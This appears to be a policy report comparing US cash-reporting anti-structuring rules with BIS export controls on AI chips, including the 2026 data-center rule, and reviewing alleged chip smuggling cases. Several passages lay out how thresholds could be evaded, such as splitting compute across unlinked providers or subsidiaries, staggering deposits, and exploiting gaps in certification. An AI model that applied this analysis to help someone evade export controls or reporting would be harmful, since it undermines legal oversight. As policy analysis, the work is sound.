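To set out to evade a report, a customer must at least know that banks report large cash transactions. But the regulation's wording doesn't require the customer to know that structuring is itself illegal, or the money to come from a crime.

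The amounts alone often don't show that a depositor meant to avoid a report. A shopkeeper who takes in about $9,000 a day and deposits it each afternoon has bank records that look the same as those of someone with $45,000 in a safe who deposits $9,000 on each of five weekdays. But the second person had all the money on the first day and held most of it back. A bill of sale for $45,000 would be strong evidence of purpose, because it would rule out the innocent explanation that the cash came in day by day.

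A customer's behavior at the counter can also be evidence of intent to avoid a report. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who seem uncomfortable giving personal information cancel a large transaction or break it up. If a customer arrives with $12,000, hears about the report and comes back with $9,000, it is hard to argue that the customer didn't know about the report or had another reason for the smaller amount. Wanting only privacy would not be a defense under the wording of the rule, because the purpose was still to avoid the report. The offense can therefore cover people whose money is lawful.

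Homeland Security officials told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what the threshold was. GAO doesn't give their reasoning, which may be that the present figure is well known after more than 50 years in place. If the figure changed every five years, as the House bill proposes, a suspect could more plausibly claim not to have known it.

### Cash paid to an ordinary business

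Car dealers, jewelers and other ordinary businesses must also report large cash payments. Their rule, § 1010.330, comes after *§ 1010.315 Exemptions for non-bank financial institutions* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations. It is the closest match to an order for chips because it applies to sellers of goods and services. A business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or in two or more related ones, must report it to the Internal Revenue Service and FinCEN on a single form.

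Transactions between the same buyer and seller within 24 hours are automatically related, even if the seller doesn't know of any plan behind them. A purchase at 4 p.m. on Monday and another at 10 a.m. on Tuesday count together, although a bank would assign them to different business days. The rule also covers a buyer's agent, so the buyer can't avoid it by sending an assistant for the second purchase.

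Transactions further apart are related if the seller "knows or has reason to know" that each belongs to a series of connected transactions. The definition sets no time limit on the series. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the knowledge a bank must have before it adds deposits together, so a seller can't avoid the duty by ignoring obvious signs.

The regulation includes worked examples, some of which appear in this table.

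| Cash the business receives | Report? |
|---|---|
| A gold dealer makes four sales of $9,000 under an unspoken agreement to sell $36,000 of gold | Yes |
| A coin dealer sells one person $9,000 of coins on each of three successive days | Yes, if the dealer knows or has reason to know that the sales are connected |
| A lawyer's client pays $8,000 one month and $4,000 the next for work on the same case | Yes |
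| An auction house sells one buyer two items in a day for $9,240 and $1,732.50, with separate bills | Yes |
| A broker's customer pays $7,500 and $5,000 at two branches on the same day, and both send their sales data to a central unit | Yes |
| A gambler bets $3,000 at each of five racetrack windows that have no reason to know of one another's customers | No |

The gold dealer has to report because the regulation defines a transaction by the underlying deal. If the parties have agreed on $36,000 of gold, the sale is one transaction even if there are four invoices. The same definition covers the lawyer's client, who may simply have paid each bill as it arrived.

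It can be hard for a coin dealer to tell whether purchases on different days are connected. They are if a collector plans to buy $27,000 of coins and spreads the purchases over three days, but perhaps not if the collector comes back each morning for something they hadn't planned to buy. The regulation doesn't explain what makes a series connected, so the dealer has to judge from what the buyer has said and done.

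This test would suit chip sellers, who often learn a lot about a buyer's plans before the first order. If a buyer asks a server maker for a quote on a 1,000-chip cluster and then places four orders of 250, the server maker has reason to know that the orders are connected, even if they are months apart.

The rule is more lenient about branches than the bank rule is. An ordinary business treats each branch as a separate recipient unless the branch, or a central office, would normally have reason to know who paid at the others. That is why the gambler can bet $15,000 in cash without a report. A business that keeps separate records for each branch may have less to report, much like a bank that asks few questions. A chip seller that handles all its orders in one system would be in the same position as the broker.

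Neither rule combines payments to unrelated businesses. If the collector buys $9,000 of coins from each of three dealers, no dealer has to file a report. As with the three banks, only the structuring offense, which also applies to this report, covers the whole $27,000.

Some buyers pay for a single purchase in installments. If the first payment is $10,000 or less, the seller adds later payments over the following year until the total exceeds $10,000, and then has 15 days to report. After a report, the count starts again. In the regulation's example, a buyer pays $11,000 on January 10, which requires a report by January 25. The buyer then pays $4,000 in February and $6,000 in March, which total exactly $10,000, so no new report is due. A payment of $12,000 on May 15 brings the new total to $22,000, and the seller must report again by May 30.

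A buyer might also try to stay under the threshold by paying partly with something other than banknotes. For retail sales of collectibles, travel and expensive consumer goods, the rule therefore generally counts cashier's checks and money orders of up to $10,000 as cash. Someone who buys $13,200 of gold coins with $6,200 in banknotes and a $7,000 cashier's check triggers a report.

A single cashier's check for $16,500 does not count as cash, because buying it with cash would already have triggered a report at the bank. A buyer could get smaller checks without triggering a report, so those do count.

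### How often do banks detect structuring?

In fiscal year 2023, financial institutions filed more than 575,000 suspicious activity reports about structuring to avoid a currency transaction report, according to GAO. That is about one for every 36 currency transaction reports. From 2019 to 2023, institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities a year, but that figure is broader because one report can list several activities, and some involve attempts to avoid other rules, such as record-keeping for funds transfers.

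These figures are counts of suspected structuring, so they don't show what share of structuring banks detect, which also depends on how much they miss. The counts may include shopkeepers who really do take in $9,000 a day, and they leave out people who spread their deposits across enough banks to avoid suspicion.

It is also unclear how many of the reports lead to convictions. Law enforcement agencies opened or downloaded structuring reports through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022, but that count includes repeat views of the same report. Agencies rarely track the results of currency transaction reports either. One exception is the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation division, which traced an average of about 35 cases a year to these reports from 2020 to 2022.

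Investigators opened only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports from 2014 to 2023 through the portal. But requiring the reports may be useful even if nobody reads them. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the requirement and change their behavior to avoid it. Many added that this makes criminals easier to catch in other ways, such as when a bank notices the structuring.

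This is plausible, because staying under the threshold is a lot of work. Depositing $1 million in cash at no more than $9,000 a time takes 112 deposits, and each one gives a bank another chance to become suspicious. But the claim comes from agencies that use the reports and want to keep them, and GAO's figures don't test it.

If the claim is right, a higher threshold would have a drawback beyond the lost reports. With a $30,000 threshold, the car seller could deposit all $27,000 at one bank with no report to evade. The person with $1 million could stay under the threshold with only 35 deposits of at most $29,000 each.

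## Which chip export rules depend on quantity, and how do they count it?

Most US export controls on AI chips apply from the first chip, so a buyer can't avoid them by splitting an order. The main exception is the data-center rule that BIS put into force on November 19, 2026. It requires a license only if a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Splitting orders doesn't avoid this rule either, because it counts the computing power those customers can use, however the data center bought the chips. But a customer may be able to avoid the license requirement by splitting the computing power it uses.

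BIS had rules against splitting orders for low-value goods long before it controlled AI chips. In January 2025 it used a similar design for an exception covering small chip orders, but it never enforced that exception.

### Low-value shipments

A license exception allows an export without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions. License Exception LVS, which dates from 1996, covers shipments of limited value to a listed group of countries. BIS lists LVS among the codes that exporters enter on their electronic export filings.

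BIS's control list sorts goods into numbered entries, and each entry either sets a dollar limit for License Exception LVS or makes it unavailable. The limit applies to the combined value of the goods in an order that fall under the same entry. In an example from BIS, an $8,000 order qualifies under a $5,000 limit because $3,500 of the goods fall under one entry and $4,500 under another. Exporters must value the goods at the selling price or the usual US market price, whichever is higher, so they can't get under the limit by putting a low price on the invoice.

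Suppose a buyer abroad wants $20,000 of parts that all fall under one entry with a $5,000 limit. BIS prohibits the exporter from presenting this as four orders, or from dividing it among shipments so that it seems to qualify. The buyer can't send in four separate orders either, because neither side may "structure or adjust orders" to get under the limit, alone or together.

As with structuring, guilt appears to depend on purpose. A repair shop that orders $5,000 of parts every month because it uses that much has done nothing wrong. Read literally, though, "adjust" also covers a buyer who wanted $6,000 of parts and cut the order to $5,000 to qualify, even if the buyer never orders the rest.

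The definition of an order also makes splitting harder. An order is a communication that expresses an intent to import goods from the exporter, and the details need not be final. A buyer who writes that it wants $20,000 of parts has therefore arguably placed one order, even if it later sends four purchase forms. The cash rule treats the gold dealer's four sales the same way.

LVS also has a yearly cap, which applies without any proof of purpose. Exports to one consignee under one entry may not exceed 12 times the limit in a calendar year, or $60,000 in this example, which is enough for one full-size order a month. The buyer who wants $20,000 of parts is far below the cap, so only the ban on splitting prevents them from buying the parts in several smaller orders.

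The cap applies to the final recipient and to any intermediate consignee, such as a distributor, so routing goods through several distributors doesn't give the final recipient a larger allowance. Using several shell firms might, because BIS's wording groups purchases by consignee and not by owner. Four firms with the same owner could then each receive $60,000 of parts.

The cap is less clear when a buyer has several sellers. BIS caps "the total value of exports" to a consignee, which seems to include sales by other exporters. But LVS doesn't require the buyer to declare those sales, so an exporter may have no way to learn of them.

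Buyers of AI servers can't use LVS, because the control-list entry for computers and circuit boards that contain AI chips, 4A090, marks the exception "N/A", according to eCFR. Bare chips have their own entry, 3A090, but BIS would have little reason to treat them more leniently. An amendment in the Federal Register (2024) confirmed that exporters may ship restricted advanced chips only under exceptions that BIS has named for them.

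### The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), published in January 2025, set out a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with several exceptions.

The exception for small orders, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, would have let exporters send one ultimate consignee up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year without a license. That is 1,699 H200s, or 448 of NVIDIA's newer GB300s at 60,000 TPP each. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China were not eligible.

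Like LVS, LPP capped what one recipient could get in a year, allowed any number of shipments within the cap and didn't raise it for buyers who used several distributors. LPP was stricter about sellers and owners. BIS explicitly counted shipments by all exporters toward the total, so a buyer couldn't get a new allowance by going to another seller. BIS also defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so four shell firms under one parent would have shared one allowance.

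Four independent traders would each have had an allowance. However, LPP did not authorize transfers within a country, so a trader who bought chips under it would have needed some other authorization to pass them on to a customer in the same country.

The count was looser when a company headquartered in a country on a separate list bought chips for another company to operate. The buyer could count those chips against the operator's limit instead of its own. A buyer that built data centers for ten operators could apparently have used all ten operators' limits.

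The exporter had to get a signed statement from the consignee before shipping and email a copy to BIS within 30 days after the export. In the statement, the consignee certified that it had not received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year. A consignee that reached the limit had to tell BIS.

The statement covered chips the buyer had already received but not those on order, which was a serious weakness. A buyer that had received nothing so far could order 1,600 H200s from each of two sellers in the same week and truthfully sign both statements. Once both orders arrived, it would have 3,200 chips, or 50,662,400 TPP, nearly twice the limit. The exports would have broken the rule, but neither seller would have seen a false statement or a total that was too high. NPLEx avoids this problem in pharmacies by adding the new box to the customer's total before the sale goes through.

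BIS would also have had trouble finding the excess from the statements alone, because they had to describe the goods in general terms but did not have to give a quantity. For exports from the United States, BIS could have compared the statements with the electronic filings, where the exporter had to enter a code for the exception.

Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment "with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000", which presumably meant that amount or more. The threshold applied to each shipment separately, so exporters could easily avoid it by splitting shipments. A shipment of 203 H200s would have required notice, but an exporter could have sent 1,600 in eight shipments of 200 without notifying BIS in advance.

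The AI Diffusion Rule also limited total chip exports to some countries. BIS explained that chips approved under a license would count toward the host country's allocation, so dividing an order among companies there would not avoid the limit. But a company that obtained a special authorization for its data centers would get its own allocation, and its chips would no longer count toward the country's.

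How well these provisions would have worked is unknown, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed several of the rule's license exceptions but kept one for chip manufacturing.

### Rules that apply from the first chip

The table lists the main licensing rules for advanced AI chips as of early December 2026. Country Group D:5 is a BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 are other BIS lists of restricted countries.

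| Where the chips are going | Does a small quantity avoid the license? |
|---|---|
| A country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 | No |
| A company anywhere abroad with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No, but most buyers with US headquarters don't need a license |
| A data center anywhere abroad that serves companies from Macau or D:5 countries remotely | Yes, if they get no more than 12,000,000 TPP in total |

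In 2025 exporters became unsure whether the rule on foreign companies with Chinese parents still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into the new worldwide license requirement, which BIS then decided not to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the rule still applies. A seller may have trouble identifying a company's ultimate parent but doesn't have to add up orders.

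BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026 because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A buyer headquartered in the United States, or with a parent company there, doesn't need a license if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This exemption gives buyers a reason to pose as American but not to split orders, because one shell firm with a convincing US parent could receive any number of chips.

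The new requirement disrupted sales almost at once. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NVIDIA had halted these shipments and that it and its partners were still working out how to comply. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported the same halt a week after the rule took effect. A rule with no minimum quantity is hard to evade by splitting purchases, but it also affects customers who want only a few chips.

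Every order for China needs a license, and quantity matters when BIS reviews the application because BIS caps total shipments at half of US sales. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that recipients must screen their own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

That cap applies to each product separately, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). If US customers have received 400,000 units of one chip, shipments of that chip to China and Macau may not exceed 200,000. A different model has its own cap, and the rule doesn't convert the two into TPP.

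The cap covers all sellers' shipments combined, so a single seller could find it hard to certify compliance. A server maker knows how many H200s it has sent to China, but the total also includes its competitors' shipments, and the limit depends on sales in the United States. The server maker would probably need those figures from NVIDIA.

### What the data-center rule counts

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

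The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls this way. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The Treasury also runs the cash-reporting system, though the two sets of rules use very different counting methods.

Under the rule, a seller needs a license for chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies to anyone who ships the chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a country.

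BIS calculates aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824, and one more takes the total over the 12,000,000 threshold. If the chips come in servers of eight, 94 servers stay under the threshold and 95 exceed it. It takes far fewer GB300s to reach the threshold. Two hundred total exactly 12,000,000 TPP, which is still allowed, and 201 exceed it.

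TPP overstates what a GB300 can do at 8 bits, so a customer that trains its models at 8 bits can get about 50% more computing power from H200s than from GB300s while staying under the threshold.

Suppose a data center in Japan has 2,000 H200s and rents 700 of them to Chinese companies. Those 700 come to 11,082,400 TPP, which is under the threshold. The data center then orders another 100 for the same customers, which would bring their total to 12,665,600 TPP and put it over the threshold. A seller that knows this needs a license for the new order, even though the 100 chips alone come to less than 1,600,000 TPP.

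The data center can't avoid this by ordering ten chips at a time from ten sellers, because the total includes the chips it already has. Spreading the purchases over several years doesn't help either. LPP would have given the buyer a new allowance every January, but under the data-center rule the 700 chips count for as long as Chinese customers can use them.

The data center could also move 100 of its existing chips from Japanese customers to Chinese ones without ordering any more. If a data center starts to provide more than the threshold after the original export, BIS requires its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a license. Data centers that were already over the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

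The rule still covers the chips after they are built into a foreign-made server. US export regulations exempt some foreign goods with only a small share of US content, but Morrison Foerster explains that sellers can't use that exemption here if they know about the prohibited use.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same chips can often be used for training. A data center therefore has to know how its customers use the chips as well as how many they rent.

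### Splitting the computing power

Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 3,000 H200s, or 47,496,000 TPP, in countries where the chips would not otherwise need a license. A quarter of that, 750 chips or 11,874,000 TPP, is just under the threshold. The table shows what happens if the company or its providers divide the purchase or the computing power.

| How the company gets the use of 3,000 H200s | Total to compare with 12,000,000 TPP | License under the data-center rule? |
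|---|---|---|
| At one data center, which bought the chips in 30 small orders | 47,496,000 | Yes |
| 750 at each of four linked sites | 47,496,000 | Yes |
| 750 at each of four unlinked sites of one provider | 11,874,000 per site | No |
| 750 at each of four providers, with no links between them | 11,874,000 per provider | No |
| 750 through each of four subsidiaries, at one data center | 47,496,000, or 11,874,000 per subsidiary | Depends on how BIS counts customers |

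Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that work together this way can count as one even if they are in different cities, and buildings on the same street can count separately if they don't.

It is unclear how close the connection has to be. Nearly every data center is on the internet, so the ability to exchange data can't be enough. But a provider might leave four sites unlinked while the customer uses its own software to divide a job among them and combine the results each night. The provider could argue that it never linked the sites, and BIS could answer that they work as a unified whole.

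Keeping the sites apart hinders some kinds of work more than others. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange data constantly, so four separate clusters of 750 are usually a poor substitute for one cluster of 3,000. They may be nearly as good for running many small experiments or for answering users' questions with a finished model. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, but the linking test is better suited to restricting training.

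Dividing the computing power among unrelated providers is like depositing $9,000 at each of three banks, because each provider compares only its own total with the threshold. Even if all four providers knew that the customer was renting 750 chips from each of them, none would be over 12,000,000 TPP unless their data centers were linked. To catch this, BIS would have to count each customer's computing power across all providers.

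It is harder to say whether a company can divide its use among several customers at one data center, because BIS describes the threshold in two ways. The rule's summary refers to significant volumes of computing power for "companies" from the restricted countries, while the background section refers to a significant volume for "an entity" from one of them. The first wording suggests adding those customers together, and the second suggests comparing each with the threshold separately.

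The difference would matter a lot to small customers. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 80 H200s at the same data center, they have 800 in total, or 12,665,600 TPP. If they count together, the data center is over the threshold, although each startup has less than an eighth of the permitted amount. If they count separately, each startup is under the threshold, but a large company has a reason to spread its use among subsidiaries.

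Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for customers from these countries separate from other customers' computing power. That advice makes most sense if BIS counts these customers together. The firm also calls the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power key issues for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

Even if the limit applies to each company separately, front firms should not get allowances of their own. BIS covers direct and indirect access "to or for" a company from a restricted country, so four firms that rent chips on behalf of one Chinese company all provide access for it. As with the cash rule's "on behalf of" wording, the arrangement is hard to detect.

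Shared pools of chips also make counting difficult. Cloud providers can assign jobs to whichever chips are free, so a customer might have access to any of 3,000 H200s but never use more than 750 at once. The customer's total is far over the threshold if every chip it could reach counts, but just under if only the most it can use at one time counts. A provider can avoid the problem by reserving 750 chips for that customer, though it then loses some of the benefit of a shared pool.

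A customer can also make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. TPP measures how fast chips can work, so a TPP threshold doesn't limit their total work. If a job takes 3,000 H200s one month and can run equally well on a smaller cluster, 757 H200s can finish it in about four months without exceeding the threshold.

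## What is known about AI chip buyers splitting orders or using shell firms?

Prosecutors announced at least seven AI chip smuggling cases between August 2025 and October 2026. They did not describe any buyer in these cases keeping orders small to stay under a quantity threshold. In one case, a network based in Hong Kong and mainland China allegedly bought through several firms and from at least two sellers. In four others, the buyers allegedly lied about who would use the chips, which let them order any number without a license. Too little is public about the other two to classify them.

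Most of this is allegation, except for the guilty pleas of Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global in the Houston case, and of Ting-Wei Sun in the Super Micro case. The last two columns of the table show whether adding up purchases across firms with the same owner, or across different sellers' records, would have exposed each scheme.

| Case | Goods | Kind | By owner? | Across sellers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
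| Houston and Hong Kong network | At least $160 million of chips | Several firms and sellers | Probably not | Only with delivery or payment details |
| Two Thai companies | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | False end user | Unclear | No, there was one seller |
| Super Micro's Asian buyer | At least $510 million of servers diverted | False end user | No | No, there was one seller |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported | False end user | No | No |
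| EarthMade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | False end user | No | Probably not |
| ALX Solutions | NVIDIA AI chips | Too little detail | Unclear | Unclear |
| Taiwan indictment | 130 B300 servers | Too little detail | Unclear | Unclear |

### The Houston and Hong Kong network

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Dennis (2026) quotes the local US attorney as calling Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*.

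Two BIS agents describe a wider network in sworn statements. Fox's statement (2025) is in the *Criminal Complaint* against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and O'Neill's (2025) is in the *Criminal Complaint* against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. The Wire China reports that both men pleaded not guilty.

Fox alleges that a Hong Kong logistics company and an affiliated supplier of AI equipment in Shenzhen got chips in the United States through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. He doesn't name the firms, but one of them, a Houston company, matches Hao Global in location, dates and goods.

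| Firm | Alleged role |
|---|---|
| Houston company | Bought at least $60 million of chips from a large US technology company |
| Singapore company | Bought 85 A100s from a retailer in Massachusetts |
| First Colorado company | Appeared on export papers as the seller of disguised goods |
| Second Colorado company | Claimed to own goods that BIS had detained |
| Yuan's Virginia company | Stored the 85 A100s and sent staff to inspect other chips |
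| German company | Appeared on papers as the recipient of the 85 A100s |

The Singapore company bought the 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, but they were shipped under the second Colorado company's name and with the Virginia company's address. The packing slip listed the recipient as the German company, which an employee of the Shenzhen supplier had registered at the German consulate in China. After BIS agents visited the warehouse holding the chips, new papers listed the Massachusetts retailer as the shipper and a company in Taiwan as the recipient.

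An order for 85 A100s is far below the thresholds in BIS's quantity rules. Even the never-enforced small-order exception required advance notice only for shipments of about 203 H200s or more, and the A100 is a weaker chip. So the extra companies can't have been there to keep the order under a threshold, but they did make it harder to see who was buying the chips and where they were going.

The network also seems to have handled large batches. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired workers to cover NVIDIA's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. In a group chat in April 2025, Gong announced a job of 60 units, which O'Neill takes to be boards that can hold eight chips each. That would be 480 chips. Another member reported that evening that the workers had finished all 60 units.

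Agents found the goods through information about a warehouse, not by counting orders. On May 10, 2025, they learned that pallets of NVIDIA chips in New Jersey were bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent went there and watched workers change the labels. BIS detained about $30.3 million of equipment, including 91 boards with eight H200s each, or 728 chips.

Adding up purchases by owner would probably not have exposed the network. Fox doesn't allege that one person owned the Houston and Singapore companies, and a straw purchaser can have a business of its own. An "on behalf of" rule would have combined their purchases only if the sellers knew about the arrangement. The Houston company received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong firm and more through front companies. Its bank was better placed to notice these payments than the seller of the chips.

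Combining the sellers' records by customer name would not have linked the purchases, because the technology company sold to the Houston firm and the Massachusetts retailer sold to the Singapore one. One US logistics company afterward received chips from both sellers, first at a warehouse in New York and later at the one in New Jersey. But the Houston company arranged to collect at least one order from the technology company's distribution center, so that seller may never have learned where the chips went next. The orders the logistics company received usually listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents.

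The technology company could have noticed from its own sales alone that at least $60 million in about eight months was a lot for a customer with virtually no assets. Those sales were perhaps less than half of what the network handled, since Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

Goods stored in one warehouse can belong to different buyers. In June 2025, according to Fox, participants circulated a document about how to explain the detained goods to BIS that listed 100 H200s as "belonging to another owner". Agents had found an invoice in the warehouse for 100 H200s sold to an Australian company, possibly the same chips. A rule that grouped everything delivered to that address would have combined the goods of at least two owners.

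The same document suggests which checks the participants feared. It called the second Colorado company "actually a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and proposed building a simple website for it. The alternative was to name the Singapore company as the seller, but the document warned that BIS might then obtain that company's international bank records.

### Orders with a false end user

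Among the other cases, the closest to splitting involves a pair of orders in the names of two Thai companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023. He said he was acting for a company in Thailand and certified that the servers were not going to China. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. After that deal stalled, he tried in April 2024 to order another 500 servers from the same seller for a second Thai company.

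In March 2026, prosecutors charged English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, alleging that the three meant to send the servers to China. Neither order went through.

The seller became suspicious after English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, NVIDIA and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement.

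A rule like the one for cash deposits would have combined the two orders into a total of 1,250 servers, because English placed both. The Department of Justice doesn't say who owned the Thai companies, so it is unclear whether a count by owner would have combined them too. But the second order looks like a new attempt under a different name rather than half of a split purchase. The seller also had good reasons to doubt English already, and would have learned little more from the combined total.

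The Super Micro case is far larger, but it allegedly involved only one buyer, so there were no separate buyers' purchases to add together. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. According to UNB, prosecutors say Liaw, a senior vice president and board member of the server maker Super Micro, and Chang, a sales manager, directed a Southeast Asian firm to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China, within five weeks in 2025 according to Hoodline (2026).

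Super Micro could see the full $2.5 billion in its own sales records, but it needed to know whether the buyer still had the servers. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to deceive anyone who checked.

Sun has since pleaded guilty (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large, and neither Super Micro nor NVIDIA is a defendant, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

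Janford Realtor was a Florida company that never handled a real estate transaction. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes it as a front for buying chips and an Alabama electronics company as a supplier. Prosecutors allege that the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. Adding these orders together would have shown how much the group bought, but not where the chips were going. The company's name was a better clue, since a real estate firm has little use for hundreds of AI chips.

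The newest US case involves EarthMade Computer, a California company that sells computer systems. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors allege that Lui used false paperwork to send servers to China through other countries. The indictment describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026).

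At that price, $300 million buys nearly 1,070 servers, or about 40 orders of the same size. Someone who added up that total across EarthMade's suppliers might have asked questions, but it would be weak evidence on its own, because a reseller is supposed to buy more than it can use. The payments look more revealing, because EarthMade received over $176 million in ten months from two Malaysian shipping companies, a strange source of money for AI servers. But EarthMade, whose owner is the defendant, was the business best placed to notice this.

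Adding up purchases also depends on the seller counting honestly. In three of the seven cases, prosecutors charged people who worked for a seller or chip maker: the two Super Micro employees, the owner of the Alabama company that supplied Janford, and several people in Taiwan. A chip seller that keeps its own count has no outside check, unlike a pharmacy connected to NPLEx.

### Cases that are hard to sort

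Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), those charged included Super Micro employees and a senior NVIDIA manager, whom prosecutors called the "central figure". The case concerns 130 B300 servers, and EconoTimes reports that 74 of them allegedly entered China. Neither account explains who placed the orders or in whose name, so it is unclear whether the group split the orders.

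In the other unsorted case, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly broke export control law through their California company, ALX Solutions, from October 2022 to July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*. Straight Arrow's *Two foreign nationals accused of sending Nvidia AI chips back to China* reports that they allegedly set up the company shortly after the chip controls took effect. A firm's age could be a useful warning sign for sellers, but it doesn't show how the firm divided its orders.

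Some buyers may not need to hide anything when they order. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that bought advanced NVIDIA chips. Some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia. This account comes from journalism, not a criminal charge. A seller that checked ownership would have found the Chinese parent but might still have been free to sell, because a sale inside the United States isn't an export.

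### Why there are no threshold cases

The lack of cases in which AI chip buyers split orders to stay under a threshold is weak evidence that they wouldn't do it, because almost no thresholds have applied to them. The alleged conduct in the US cases took place between October 2022 and late 2025. Even a single chip needed a license to be shipped to China then, but shipments to countries such as Thailand often needed none at any quantity, so a buyer who could pass as Thai had no reason to keep its orders small.

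Fox does mention one threshold, for the electronic filing that exporters must make when goods are worth $2,500 or more. Splitting an order of AI chips can't avoid this filing. The 85 A100s were worth about $7,800 each, so even one chip exceeded the threshold, and goods that need a license require a filing whatever their value.

The data-center rule now sets a total that buyers have a reason to evade, but it has been in force only since November 19, 2026. Prosecutors took six months to charge Yuan after BIS detained the goods in New Jersey, and 29 months to charge English after his first order. With similar delays, the first case about splitting computing power among data centers would become public between May 2027 and April 2029.

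Successful order splitting might never lead to a case, because prosecutors can find false labels or a fake end user more easily than a set of orders that each look ordinary. Renting from several unlinked data centers might not lead to one either, since it may be legal.

The seven cases show that buyers were willing to set up companies, borrow names and pay intermediaries to get chips. Splitting orders requires the same steps. Pharmacy customers and bank depositors started splitting their purchases and deposits once a threshold made it worthwhile, and the chip cases give no reason to expect chip buyers to behave differently.

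### The $974 million total

Dennis adds up the amounts in four of the US cases and gets about $974 million:

| Case | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted to China |
| EarthMade | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled |
| Houston | $160 million | Chips exported or attempted |
| Janford | $3.89 million | Money received from China |

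This is a total of what prosecutors have charged, not an estimate of how many chips reach China illegally. It mixes completed exports with failed ones, and the value of goods with payments for them. The total would have been about $3 billion if Dennis had used the $2.5 billion that Super Micro's Asian buyer spent instead of the $510 million allegedly diverted.

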